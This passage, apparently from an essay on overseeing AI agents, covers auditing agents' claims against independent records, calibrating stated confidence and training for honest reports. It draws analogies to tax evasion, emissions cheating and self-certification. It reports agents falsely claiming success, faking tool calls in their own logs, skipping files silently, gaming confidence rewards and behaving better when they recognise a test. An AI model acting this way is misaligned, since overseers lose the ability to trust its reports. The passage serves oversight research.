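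The equivalent in an agent's log is a bad event that the report does not mention, such as the files that some agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests left unread without saying so. The airline's agent might refund the right customer but accidentally cancel another passenger's seat. An audit that checks only the report's claims would find the refund and pass the report. To catch the cancellation, the airline has to start with changes in the booking system or with customer complaints and check which ones appear in the agent's reports. The nursing homes also show why the airline shouldn't reward the agent with the fewest reported problems before making that comparison.

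### Better behaviour on monitored days

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if people know when it will happen. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to estimate pollution near these monitors every day and found that the air was significantly worse on the days they were off.

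Neither weather nor commuting follows a six-day cycle, and the schedule falls on each day of the week in turn, so on average the monitored days should be like any others. People who knew the dates must therefore have caused the drop in pollution on those days. Zou found that they did so mainly when pollution was already high and the city risked breaking the federal limit, and that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. On average, pollution was only around 1.6 percent lower on those days.

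In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

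Scheduled certification has a mild version of this weakness. The Cyber AB paid for a practice assessment before its official one, and it describes its ongoing work to keep its systems in the condition the assessors approved. Preparing is fine, and assessments are partly meant to encourage it, but a three-year certificate gives little evidence about the third year. Davies made a related complaint when she told an industry audience that the department wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments".

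An AI agent could learn which days or task types get audited, as the cities did from the calendar, or recognise a test from its surroundings, as the cars did. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have done something like the second in peralice's experiment, where it took far fewer shortcuts when the prompt called the environment a benchmark.

An overseer can check for this as Zou did, with a record that covers both audited and unaudited tasks. The airline's payments database records every refund, so the airline can compare how often refunds are missing in a test environment, in live work that the agent expects someone to review, and in live work that it doesn't. A large gap means that the test results are a poor guide to the agent's live work.

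The airline can check a refund a day later because the database entry is still there, whereas air-quality regulators could not go back and sample the previous day's air. The airline can therefore wait until the agent has submitted its reports before choosing at random which ones to audit, so the agent has no audit date to prepare for. This doesn't help if the agent recognises that the whole task is a staged test, in which case the airline needs to audit real work.

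### When self-reports are worth having

These failures don't show that the regulators should have inspected everyone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Responses to Public Comment* (2024) estimates that companies at CMMC's middle level will need 10,942 outside assessments a year, at about 526 hours each, or nearly 5.8 million hours in total. At the end of 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors. By August 2026, according to The Cyber AB, there were over 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors, but they had certified only about 2,000 companies since early 2025. GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. A plan to check everyone can end up checking hardly anyone if there are too few assessors, as has happened so far. Outside assessors also have their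 own incentives because the companies they assess hire them, an arrangement that went badly with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Self-reporting also gave the department information it would not otherwise have had. The average contractor in CyberSheath's surveys gave itself −25 in 2022, on a scale where full compliance is 110. A contractor has little reason to understate its security to a customer, so a bad score is more believable than a good one. Similarly, an agent's report that it failed usually deserves more trust than its report that it succeeded, though agents sometimes overlook their own successes.

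The contractors' later improvement may be partly real too. In 2026, for the first time, at least four in ten said they had adopted each of five important protections, such as multifactor authentication and secure backups. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 63 percent of companies that had undergone an outside review said they passed on the first attempt. Companies presumably expect to pass when they book a review, so their own assessments were still well short of reliable, and the 63 percent figure is itself a self-report. That pass rate is still far better than the inspector general's ten failures out of ten in 2022, although the companies and the tests were different.

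American power plants show that self-reports can be accurate. Large coal plants must measure their sulphur dioxide continuously with instruments in the chimney and send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. The plants own and run the instruments, so this is self-reporting. *Estimation of SO2 emissions using OMI retrievals* (Fioletov et al., 2011) compared the reports with satellite measurements taken near the largest plants. Both showed sulphur dioxide falling by a little under half between the middle and the end of the 2000s.

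Power companies have less room to shade a report than nursing homes do, though they aren't obviously more honest. An instrument produces the number, and rules fix how the plant must test that instrument. No employee has to decide whether an event was serious enough to count. Similarly, taxpayers misreport wages far less than income that nobody else reports to the tax office. An airline can get closer to the power plant's position by filling the status field from the payments system rather than from the agent's description of what it did.

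### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The comparison between firms and AI agents holds best for incentives and evidence, since both may do better by reporting success than by admitting a gap. The remedies that worked on firms without relying on their honesty, such as checking reports against someone else's records, should work on agents for the same reason. But agents also differ from firms, and some of the differences make the overseer's job easier.

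Firms make their mistakes separately, while copies of a model make many of the same ones. Suppose 1,000 contractors each have a 5 percent chance of filing a false report. If they err independently, about 50 reports will be false, and the number will rarely fall outside the range from 36 to 64. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of an agent handle the same kind of refund, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model misreads the payment system's error message. The expected number of false reports is still 50, but the actual number will probably be either zero or 1,000. The basic acceptance rule treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the average loss. An airline that could absorb 50 angry customers but not 1,000 should treat them differently.

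Audits are more informative when copies of an AI model share errors. If one copy misreads an error message, auditors have a reason to search every other copy's work for the same message, whereas one contractor's false score reveals little about other contractors. These findings apply only until the model is replaced. CMMC certificates last three years because a company's systems usually change gradually, but a developer can replace a model overnight.

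Agents also leave much fuller records than firms do. An assessor who visits a contractor sees documents, a few interviews and a handful of tests. Someone auditing an agent can often read every command it ran, which is how Smyth and colleagues identified files an agent had never touched. The log has to come from the surrounding software, though, because an agent that writes its own log can falsify it, as the faked tool calls in METR's transcripts show. Even a complete log may not show whether the result is right.

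The comparison between regulated companies and AI agents is weakest on punishment. LOGZONE, a contractor that government assessors had scored at −170, paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet the security requirements. An agent has no money or contracts to lose, and any reputation it has belongs to its developer. A threat in the prompt may change what the agent writes, but it faces nothing like a fine afterwards. The developer and the firm that deploys the agent do have something to lose. The developer can change how it trains the model, and the firm can take work away from the agent. Liability for fraud and leniency for those who confess can therefore affect an agent only through one of them.

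The contractors' complaints about cost helped to suspend the outside checks on them. Unlike the contractors, an AI agent will not lobby to stop its audits, but the airline's own managers might if the audits slow down refunds and skipping them would save money this quarter.

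## Choosing claims that can be checked against an independent record

An overseer first has to decide what the agent must certify. An airline could ask its agent to certify that it has solved the customer's problem, or that the payments database shows a $686 refund to the customer's card. The airline can check the second claim by looking up the refund, but it has no record against which to check the first. Tax offices have the best data on how much this difference matters, because many people report some income that the office already knows about and some that it doesn't.

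### Income that someone else also reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with Denmark's tax agency on a stratified sample of about 42,800 people, drawn separately from groups such as employees and the self-employed. Inspectors examined every item on the returns of a randomly chosen half, who had no warning when they filed. Inspectors did not audit the other half.

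Danish employers, banks and pension funds report each person's income to the tax agency, which sends out tax returns with those figures filled in. Taxpayers then correct the figures and add any other income. The inspectors found that people had evaded about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties also reported, and about 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income was 5 percent of the total but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion.

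The 37 percent is a share of net self-reported income, in which gains and losses almost cancel out, so the denominator is small. When only positive income is counted, the evasion rates were 15.8 percent for self-reported income and 0.2 percent for the rest. Inspectors also miss income that leaves no trace, so true evasion of self-reported income is probably higher than they found. All these percentages come from the working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe evasion as "close to zero" where third parties report income and "substantial" where they do not.

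American estimates show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates that in tax years 2014 to 2016, people misreported 1 percent of income that others report and withhold tax from, such as wages. The estimate is 6 percent for income that others report without withholding tax, and 55 percent for income with little or no outside reporting, such as a sole trader's profits. The IRS's later projections (2024) rest largely on the same audits, so they don't independently confirm the pattern. An update due in fall 2025 is late, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

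In the Danish data, evasion was 11.6 percent of the self-employment income that people reported themselves, but only 0.9 percent of the self-employment income that a client also reported. This is evidence against the idea that business owners evade more tax than wage earners simply because they are more willing to cheat. Whether people had self-reported income, and how much, explained whose returns needed correcting much better than traits such as age, sex, church membership and the size of the employer did. Kleven and colleagues don't make a firm causal claim, though, because nobody assigned third-party reporting to income at random.

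Their explanation is that matching makes cheating easy to detect. The Danish agency systematically compares tax returns with the third-party reports, so a worker who leaves out a salary is almost certain to be caught, even without an audit. The agency audits only about 4 percent of taxpayers in an ordinary year and rarely fines anyone, which might make evasion look attractive, but the audit rate is a poor guide to the risk this worker faces.

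The airline's equivalent is an automatic lookup of every refund its agent reports. Suppose a lookup costs 5 cents, a staff check costs $5, and a false claim loses the airline $200. Switching from staff checks to lookups then lowers the acceptance rule's threshold from 2.5 percent to 0.025 percent. Hardly any agent is that reliable, so the airline should look up every refund and save its staff for claims that no record covers. It should expect most of the remaining false claims to be among these. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the budget watchdog CRFB, attributes $179 billion of a projected $381 billion in underreported US individual income tax to income with little or no outside reporting. In the Danish experiment, audits and warning letters likewise changed only what people reported about income that nobody else reported.

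Checking a taxpayer's report against a third party's works only if the third party doesn't help the taxpayer cheat. Kleven and colleagues assume it doesn't, but note that a small firm and its employee may be able to agree on a false figure. An AI agent often needs no accomplice because it writes the supposed record itself. For example, it writes the notes in a customer's file and triggers the confirmation email. A dashboard that copies the agent's status field will always match the agent's report.

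### When the customer can see the result

The closest AI parallel to third-party reporting is the telecom part of Advani's customer-service data. In telecom, the simulated customer could verify the state independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could change the company's records. Agents falsely reported success in 15 of 442 telecom failures, or 3 percent, compared with nearly half of the failures in the other two domains. They also succeeded more often in telecom. If they claimed all of those successes, their claim error rate was about 0.4 percent, compared with 11 percent for airline and 12 percent for retail.

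This doesn't establish that the customer's view of the result caused the drop. Advani had only one domain of this type, and telecom tasks differ from the others in ways besides who can see the state. The phrases that Advani searched for may also suit a refund better than a repaired phone connection, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even if every telecom message too ambiguous to classify was a false success, the rate would be 21 percent, less than half the airline rate.

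If the customer's view did make the difference, the customer may have told the agent that the phone still didn't work, which would have corrected the agent before it wrote its closing message. Or the agent may have been more careful because a false claim would be easy to spot. Showing the agent the contradicting record and letting it try again fixes honest errors, even if the agent has no fear of being caught. A cleaner experiment would give the same tasks to the same agents and switch the customer's view on and off at random.

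Advani's other dataset, the simulated personal apps, shows that a record helps only if someone checks it. Agents marked 94.5 percent of their failures in the music app as successes, compared with 65.2 percent in the shopping app. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order, than when it consists mostly of reading. But the shopping app's rate is still very high, even though its database held the correct outcome in every case.

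### Confirmations that prove nothing

An agent can also consult the wrong evidence. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on six models on 519 tasks across seven test websites. Each agent attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers introduced a realistic problem, such as a slow network or a hidden button. The researchers judged success from the data on the site's server, regardless of what the agent reported or the page displayed.

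In 504 of the 3,114 runs with a problem, the site answered a request with a forged message of success and changed nothing on the server. Agents failed 70 percent of these runs, and the failure rate ranged from 62 to 94 percent across models. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item on an imitation of Amazon's site, received the forged message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

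The agent had some evidence for its claim, unlike an agent that invents a result, but that evidence was only a message replying to its own request. It could have checked the order's status, which was the record of the outcome. On the interventions that mainly tested whether someone verifies a result, human volunteers passed 85 percent of a smaller set of tasks at their first attempt, while the best agent passed 41 percent of the full set.

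Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the relevant data before they declare a task finished. The airline should apply the same principle to its own lookups. If it fills the status field from the payment system's immediate reply to the agent, it will record a success even when the bank rejects the refund an hour later. It should instead query the database once the refund has had time to settle.

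Depending on the agent, 54 to 85 percent of the runs declared finished had failed across all the problems that Yin and colleagues introduced. Four of the six agents declared nearly every run finished, so their declarations carried almost no information. The agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65 percent of runs finished, but 55 and 58 percent of those runs, respectively, had failed. The airline shouldn't use these figures as claim error rates for ordinary work, because the problems were designed to trip agents up and because an agent can declare a run finished without claiming that it succeeded. The figures do show that a bare "finished" can be a very poor indicator of success when something goes wrong in the system the agent is operating.

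### Which false claims a test can expose

Some claims are about what an agent can do rather than what it has done. Suppose the airline's agent says it can tell a settled refund from a pending one. A tester can show it one of each, with the labels removed. If the two look the same to the agent, it will give the same answer to both, and at least one answer will be wrong.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart, a tester who can tell them apart will catch it by trying both. But no test of the agent's behaviour can refute a false claim that it cannot tell them apart, because the agent only has to give both inputs the same answer, just as an honest but less capable agent would.

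The proof covers an agent's claims that it can distinguish inputs, not its claims of task success. An agent that can distinguish settled from pending refunds may still handle both badly. The proof also treats randomness in the agent's answers as part of the input. In practice, an agent that guesses might get one pair right by luck, so a tester needs to try several pairs.

Task reports offer a looser parallel. An airline's database can refute either "I issued the refund" or "I did not issue the refund", because it shows whether the refund was entered. "I was unable to issue the refund" is harder to refute, since an agent that barely tried can leave much the same record as one that met a real obstacle. The airline can usually accept that the refund is still outstanding, but it should let someone else try before concluding that the refund is impossible.

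Mahran also considers an evaluator who watches an agent through several sources, one of which the agent controls. If the evaluator compares the sources and the agent cannot tamper with the others, the agent can hide only what none of the other sources would show. The airline's agent controls its own report but not the payments or booking databases, so it cannot hide a missing refund. It can hide that it never opened the fare rules, because both databases would look the same either way. A third database that records only refunds would not help catch this, however reliable it was. The airline needs a log of the files the agent opened, written by the surrounding software.

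### Splitting up "the migration is complete"

Suppose an airline asks an agent to move all its bookings from an old database to a new one, and the agent reports that "the migration is complete". That could mean the agent has copied the data, or that customers are already using the new system. An overseer can't check the claim until someone decides what it means.

The overseer should replace a general claim that the task succeeded with narrower claims. For each one, the overseer should name a record that would look different if the claim were false, then find out who writes that record and whether the agent can alter it.

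| Claim | Record that would contradict it | Who writes the record | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every old booking is in the new database | A list of booking numbers found in only one database | A comparison script that staff run | Yes, if it can delete old bookings, so staff should save a read-only copy first |
| The details of each booking are unchanged | Bookings whose contents differ from the saved copy | The same script | Yes, if it can edit the script or the saved copy |
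| The website uses the new database | Customer requests still arriving at the old one | The old database server | Only with administrator rights |
| Customers can find and change bookings | Failed test bookings made from outside the airline | A separate monitoring service | No, unless it has a login for the service |
| Staff can restore the old data | A failed trial restoration on a spare machine | The backup software | Yes, if it can overwrite the backups |
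| The agent changed nothing else | Entries for changes to unrelated data | The database's change log | Only with administrator rights |

The choice of record matters as much as the wording of the claim. A count of bookings would be a poor test of the first item, because the totals would still match if the agent lost 300 of two million bookings and duplicated another 300. A list of booking numbers would reveal the loss.

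The third item guards against the problem in Greenblatt's asynchronous-code example, where the program kept using the old functions. Similarly, customers could keep booking flights normally while the new database went unused. For the last item, the overseer starts from the change log instead of the agent's report, as investigators started from hospital bills to find falls that the nursing homes had not reported.

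Several answers in the last column are "yes", and the best response is usually to change the agent's permissions before the job starts. Preventing the agent from deleting backups is easier than working out later whether it did. If the migration needs administrator rights, the database can send each log entry to another server that the agent cannot reach.

The agent should answer each item with "done", "not done" or "not checked", so that it can report a gap honestly. The overseer's software should then fetch the records itself, because a screenshot or a pasted test result from the agent is still part of the agent's report.

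A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules on the way there. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27 to 78 percent of the runs they examined that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. If the airline's agent has to get approval before it switches the website over, the approval needs its own line in the table, with a record from the approval system. The list will still omit whatever its author didn't think of, so staff should add an item whenever a complaint about a migration reported as complete reveals unfinished work that the list didn't cover.

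### Work that leaves no record

Research and analysis tasks rarely produce a database entry that shows whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the airline asks its agent why refund requests rose in October. The agent reports that it read all 400 complaints, that 62 percent of them mention a cancelled route, and that the cancellation caused the rise.

Staff can still check the first two claims. The software's log records which complaints the agent opened, although opening a complaint doesn't prove the agent understood it. Staff can test the 62 percent figure by sorting a random sample of the complaints without seeing how the agent sorted them.

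No record shows what caused the rise, but the airline can use its booking data to test predictions that follow from the agent's explanation. If the cancelled route was responsible, requests should have risen mainly among passengers booked on it, and the rise should have begun after the announcement. The airline should choose such tests itself or have the agent commit to them before seeing the results, because an agent that chooses them afterwards can pick the ones that support its explanation. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, but the airline has more reason to act on it than if it had only the agent's claim.

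A report that the agent found nothing is especially hard to check, because the airline will read "I found no security flaws" whether there are no flaws or the agent missed them all. The airline can plant some known flaws among the files, as Smyth and colleagues did, and count how many the agent finds. The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and an agent that recognises them as a test may search harder than usual.

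Some judgements can't be checked against any record, such as whether the agent weighed the evidence sensibly or overlooked a better explanation. The airline should treat these as advice and leave them out of what the agent certifies. Tax offices have the same problem with income that no third party reports. They still have to send inspectors, including to some randomly chosen taxpayers to measure how much income goes unreported. If the airline is using the agent's analysis to decide whether to reopen a route, paying an expert to spend an afternoon checking it would cost little compared with a mistake. If it only wants a paragraph for an internal newsletter, it can probably accept the agent's judgement without a check.

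## Getting more honest and better calibrated reports

When no record can show whether a claim is true, the overseer has to rely mostly on the agent's report, and a bare "done" provides very little information. The airline can also ask the agent how likely it is that the task succeeded, or tell it to look for faults in its work before reporting. Developers can reward honest reports during training.

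### Asking for a probability

If an agent's stated confidence were reliable, the airline could accept reports made with 99 percent confidence and check those made with 70 percent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents can estimate their chance of success reliably. They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that typically require changes to several files. Before each attempt, one copy of the model estimated the chance of success from the task and the original code alone. After the attempt, a fresh copy read the task and the finished patch, explored the code without being able to change it, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

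| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every model predicted more than twice the success it achieved. The estimates they made after the work were also poor at ranking good patches above bad ones, with AUROCs not far above the chance level of 0.5.

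The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better for all three models, despite using less information. With only 100 tasks, differences this small could be chance, but one case suggests how they might arise. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The copy that saw only the task gave a 45 percent chance of success, because it doubted that the agent would find the exact name of an option in the browser's engine. The copy that saw the patch thought its logic looked sound and gave 82 percent, but the patch failed.

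*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes similar overconfidence to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already chosen. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the reviewing copy had not written the patch. A patch also seems to be persuasive simply because it looks plausible.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the work was under way. Claude's average confidence fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters. It fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed, so an overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

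### What recalibration can and cannot fix

An overseer who has audited enough past claims can correct the exaggeration. One common method, Platt scaling, uses past results to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into an estimated success rate, so that a stated 73 percent might become 35 percent. The usual measure of the remaining error is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the overseer groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

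The corrected scores were no better at separating good patches from bad ones. The curve always rises, so the correction doesn't change how the patches rank, and the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Suppose the airline's agent reports success on 200 difficult refunds. It gives 80 percent confidence to 100 of them, of which 40 went through, and 66 percent to the other 100, of which 30 went through. Recalibration changes 80 to 40 and 66 to 30, which cuts the calibration error from 0.38 to zero but leaves the AUROC at about 0.55. If a check costs $5 and an unchecked false claim costs $30, leaving a claim unchecked costs $18 on average in the first group and $21 in the second. Both amounts exceed the cost of a check, so the airline should check every claim, whatever the agent's confidence.

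Suppose a second agent gives 99 percent to each of the 70 real refunds and 90 percent to each of the 130 failures. Its calibration error is 0.59, even worse than the first agent's. But recalibration changes 99 percent to 100 and 90 percent to zero, and the airline can then accept the first group and redo the second without checking either. An overseer should therefore look at the AUROC before relying on recalibrated scores.

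If a score ranks tasks poorly, most of the information in it after recalibration comes from the audits. If the airline replaced all of the first agent's scores with 35 percent, the calibration error would be zero too. That would help a manager who had believed the original scores, but the airline already knew the 35 percent from its audits. The airline would also have to recalibrate again after a model update or a change in the mix of refunds.

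### Confidence in newer models

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including members of the GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 families, on 100 simulated household tasks. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, or undid something the agent had achieved. After each action, the agent judged whether it had made progress, changed nothing or lost progress, and gave its confidence in that judgement.

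A model's confidence can be well calibrated even if it barely distinguishes correct judgements from incorrect ones. Recalibration cut the error in Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence about these judgements from 20 percentage points to 0.03, but all the corrected scores fell within a narrow band around its average accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.53 across all tasks and 0.50, the level expected by chance, within a task.

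The models did better at the end of a task, when they listed the requirements they had met and gave the probability that the list was exactly right. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 for Gemini to 0.86 for GPT-6.1 Terra, and six of the eight models scored above 0.80. No single estimate in the SWE-bench Pro tests did better than 0.64, but the two sets of figures measure different things. In the household test, an agent that correctly lists a requirement as unmet counts as right, even though its task failed. The household tasks also ranged from waving a hand to multi-step chores, so an agent could rank its answers fairly well just by being less sure about harder tasks. Even so, these results give an overseer some reason to test a new model's confidence before dismissing it.

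Some newer models overestimate their own success, while others underestimate it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents that had rebuilt a program from scratch to guess their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low.

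Opus 5's caution is less reassuring than it sounds because its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8 percent, which left it little room to guess too high. On one program where Opus 5 and Sol scored only 7 and 14.5 percent, both guessed about 70. An overseer therefore can't subtract a standard 20 points from every agent's estimate. Each model needs its own correction, and the overseer should separately check what each model reports when it fails.

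Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make agents' self-reports better calibrated. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that it had almost no effect on how far agents overestimated their scores, but that better information improved their calibration.

An overseer who runs an open-weight model can predict its success from its internal activations, the values it computes on the way to its output, instead of relying on the number it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this for three small coding models. The best classifier in each test had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. However, the classifiers needed between 200 and about 1,000 tasks with known outcomes, and an airline that rents a model through a vendor's interface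 usually can't see its activations.

### Asking for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing copy to find problems with a patch, such as unusual inputs the code would mishandle, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. They then asked it for a probability.

| Model | Calibration error, standard review | Calibration error, fault-finding | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, fault-finding |
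|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but an overconfident agent will also look better calibrated if it subtracts the same amount from every estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex did almost exactly that. Its confidence fell by similar amounts on good and bad patches, 11 points for one group and 12 for the other, so the prompt did not help it tell them apart. Applying Platt scaling to its ordinary estimates gave far better calibration without a second review.

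Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Searching for faults seems to have helped these two models tell bad patches from good ones, though with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

In one case, a patch was supposed to make a library website return a new type of book identifier, but it failed. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85 percent chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25 percent chance.

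A fault-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for a standard one, and took nearly twice as many steps. The extra 29 cents is cheap compared with a $5 check by a person, if the review finds anything. To find out, the airline can run both prompts on a few hundred claims it has already audited and compare how far confidence falls on the true claims and on the false ones. If it falls equally on both, the airline should drop the fault-finding prompt and recalibrate.

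Even with this prompt, all three models remained overconfident, Claude by 20 points and Gemini by 40. Across the models, the share of failed patches given at least 70 percent confidence fell from 72 to 45 percent. An overseer who accepted every patch at or above that threshold would still have accepted nearly half of the failures.

The list of faults may be more useful than the probability that follows it. A programmer can confirm in a few minutes that a named function drops a field, but can't check "25 percent" that way. The airline could therefore have staff check the specific faults the agent lists and ignore its overall verdict. An empty list should be treated as only weak evidence of success, since the agent may have missed a fault.

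The airline shouldn't be reassured when several models agree either, because separate AI reviewers are useful only if they don't all make the same mistake. Before the work began, the three models all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The effect of a prompt depends on the habits a model learned in training. Standard training on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure the model says it is, so it does not penalize false certainty.

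A *proper scoring rule* supplies that pressure. It scores a stated probability against what happened, in such a way that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. If *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

penalty = (*q* − *a*)²

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of a certain kind, and its penalty is the squared difference between the probability of success it reports and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it reports 60 percent, the penalty is 0.16 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, or 0.24 on average. The average rises to 0.33 if it reports 90 percent and to 0.25 if it reports 50 percent. For a true success rate *p* and a reported probability *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects just the second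 term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Some penalties that look sensible don't work this way. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, without the square, the same agent would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60 percent and only 0.40 by saying 100 percent, so the rule would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can't gain under this scheme by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. That avoids the penalty but earns zero, while an attempt with probability *p* of success, honestly reported, earns *p*² on average.

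Some other proper scoring rules do leave this loophole open. The logarithmic rule penalises a forecast of 50 percent by 0.69 whether or not the answer is correct, so an honest attempt with even odds would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models game badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

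Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that drew on several paragraphs of text, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training left it with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training with the Brier penalty changed these to 0.03 and 0.69 and hardly affected accuracy (62.1 percent instead of 63.0). On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the penalty had a calibration error of 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but seven times its own error on the training material. An overseer whose tasks differ from the developer's training tasks should expect a calibration error closer to 0.21 than to 0.03.

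*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea from single questions to agents that take many steps. At each step the agent stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task, and training scored each estimate against the final outcome. In a text-based household simulation, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

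Hathidara points out that much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, closer to the roughly 6 percent of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Ranking in the first three steps improved more modestly, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement from the training. The agent had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but it still couldn't tell when a particular attempt was failing. In a second simulation, the trained agent gained some ability to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, but only early in an attempt. This kind of training could help the airline decide which refunds to send to staff from the start. It is much less useful for deciding whether to believe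 a report that a particular refund has gone through.

Training against outcomes also requires someone to determine the outcomes. If the grader mistakes good-looking failures for successes, a proper scoring rule will train the agent to predict the grader's verdict rather than whether the task succeeded.

### Training an agent to decline

An agent can also avoid a false claim by admitting that it can't do the task. In the Princeton study *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B together. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test intended to expose a bug or let the program pass. The rewards depended on both copies' actions, so they differed between a wrong program that the auditor caught and one that it missed.

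When the solver rarely errs, the auditor has little to gain from looking, so no fixed set of rewards keeps both behaving well. A controller therefore adjusted the rewards during training. It aimed for outcomes that the researchers had scored in advance: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected error.

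Before training, 61.9 percent of the solver's responses were wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations. After training, 28.6 percent were, which is 52 percent lower than with the best of the other training methods they tried. On a separate set of programming problems, the trained solver's share was 56.8 percent, compared with 84 percent for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

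The trained solver declined much more often, and on those separate problems it solved fewer overall than the model with the fixed reward. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false claim does. An airline would usually rather have a refund request returned as "could not do this" than send the customer a false confirmation, but it still needs staff to process the returned requests. Rewarding refusals can also produce too many of them. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver on its own and rewarded it for declining, it ended up declining almost everything.

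The experiment ran each version of the training only once, on a small model, and used programming problems where tests can check whether an answer is correct. More than half of the trained solver's responses to the separate problems were still wrong programs, so the result is better evidence for the method than for trusting the model.

### Confessions

Both of these methods need a grader that knows whether the work succeeded. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't. It works as follows:

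1. The model answers the user as usual, and training rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
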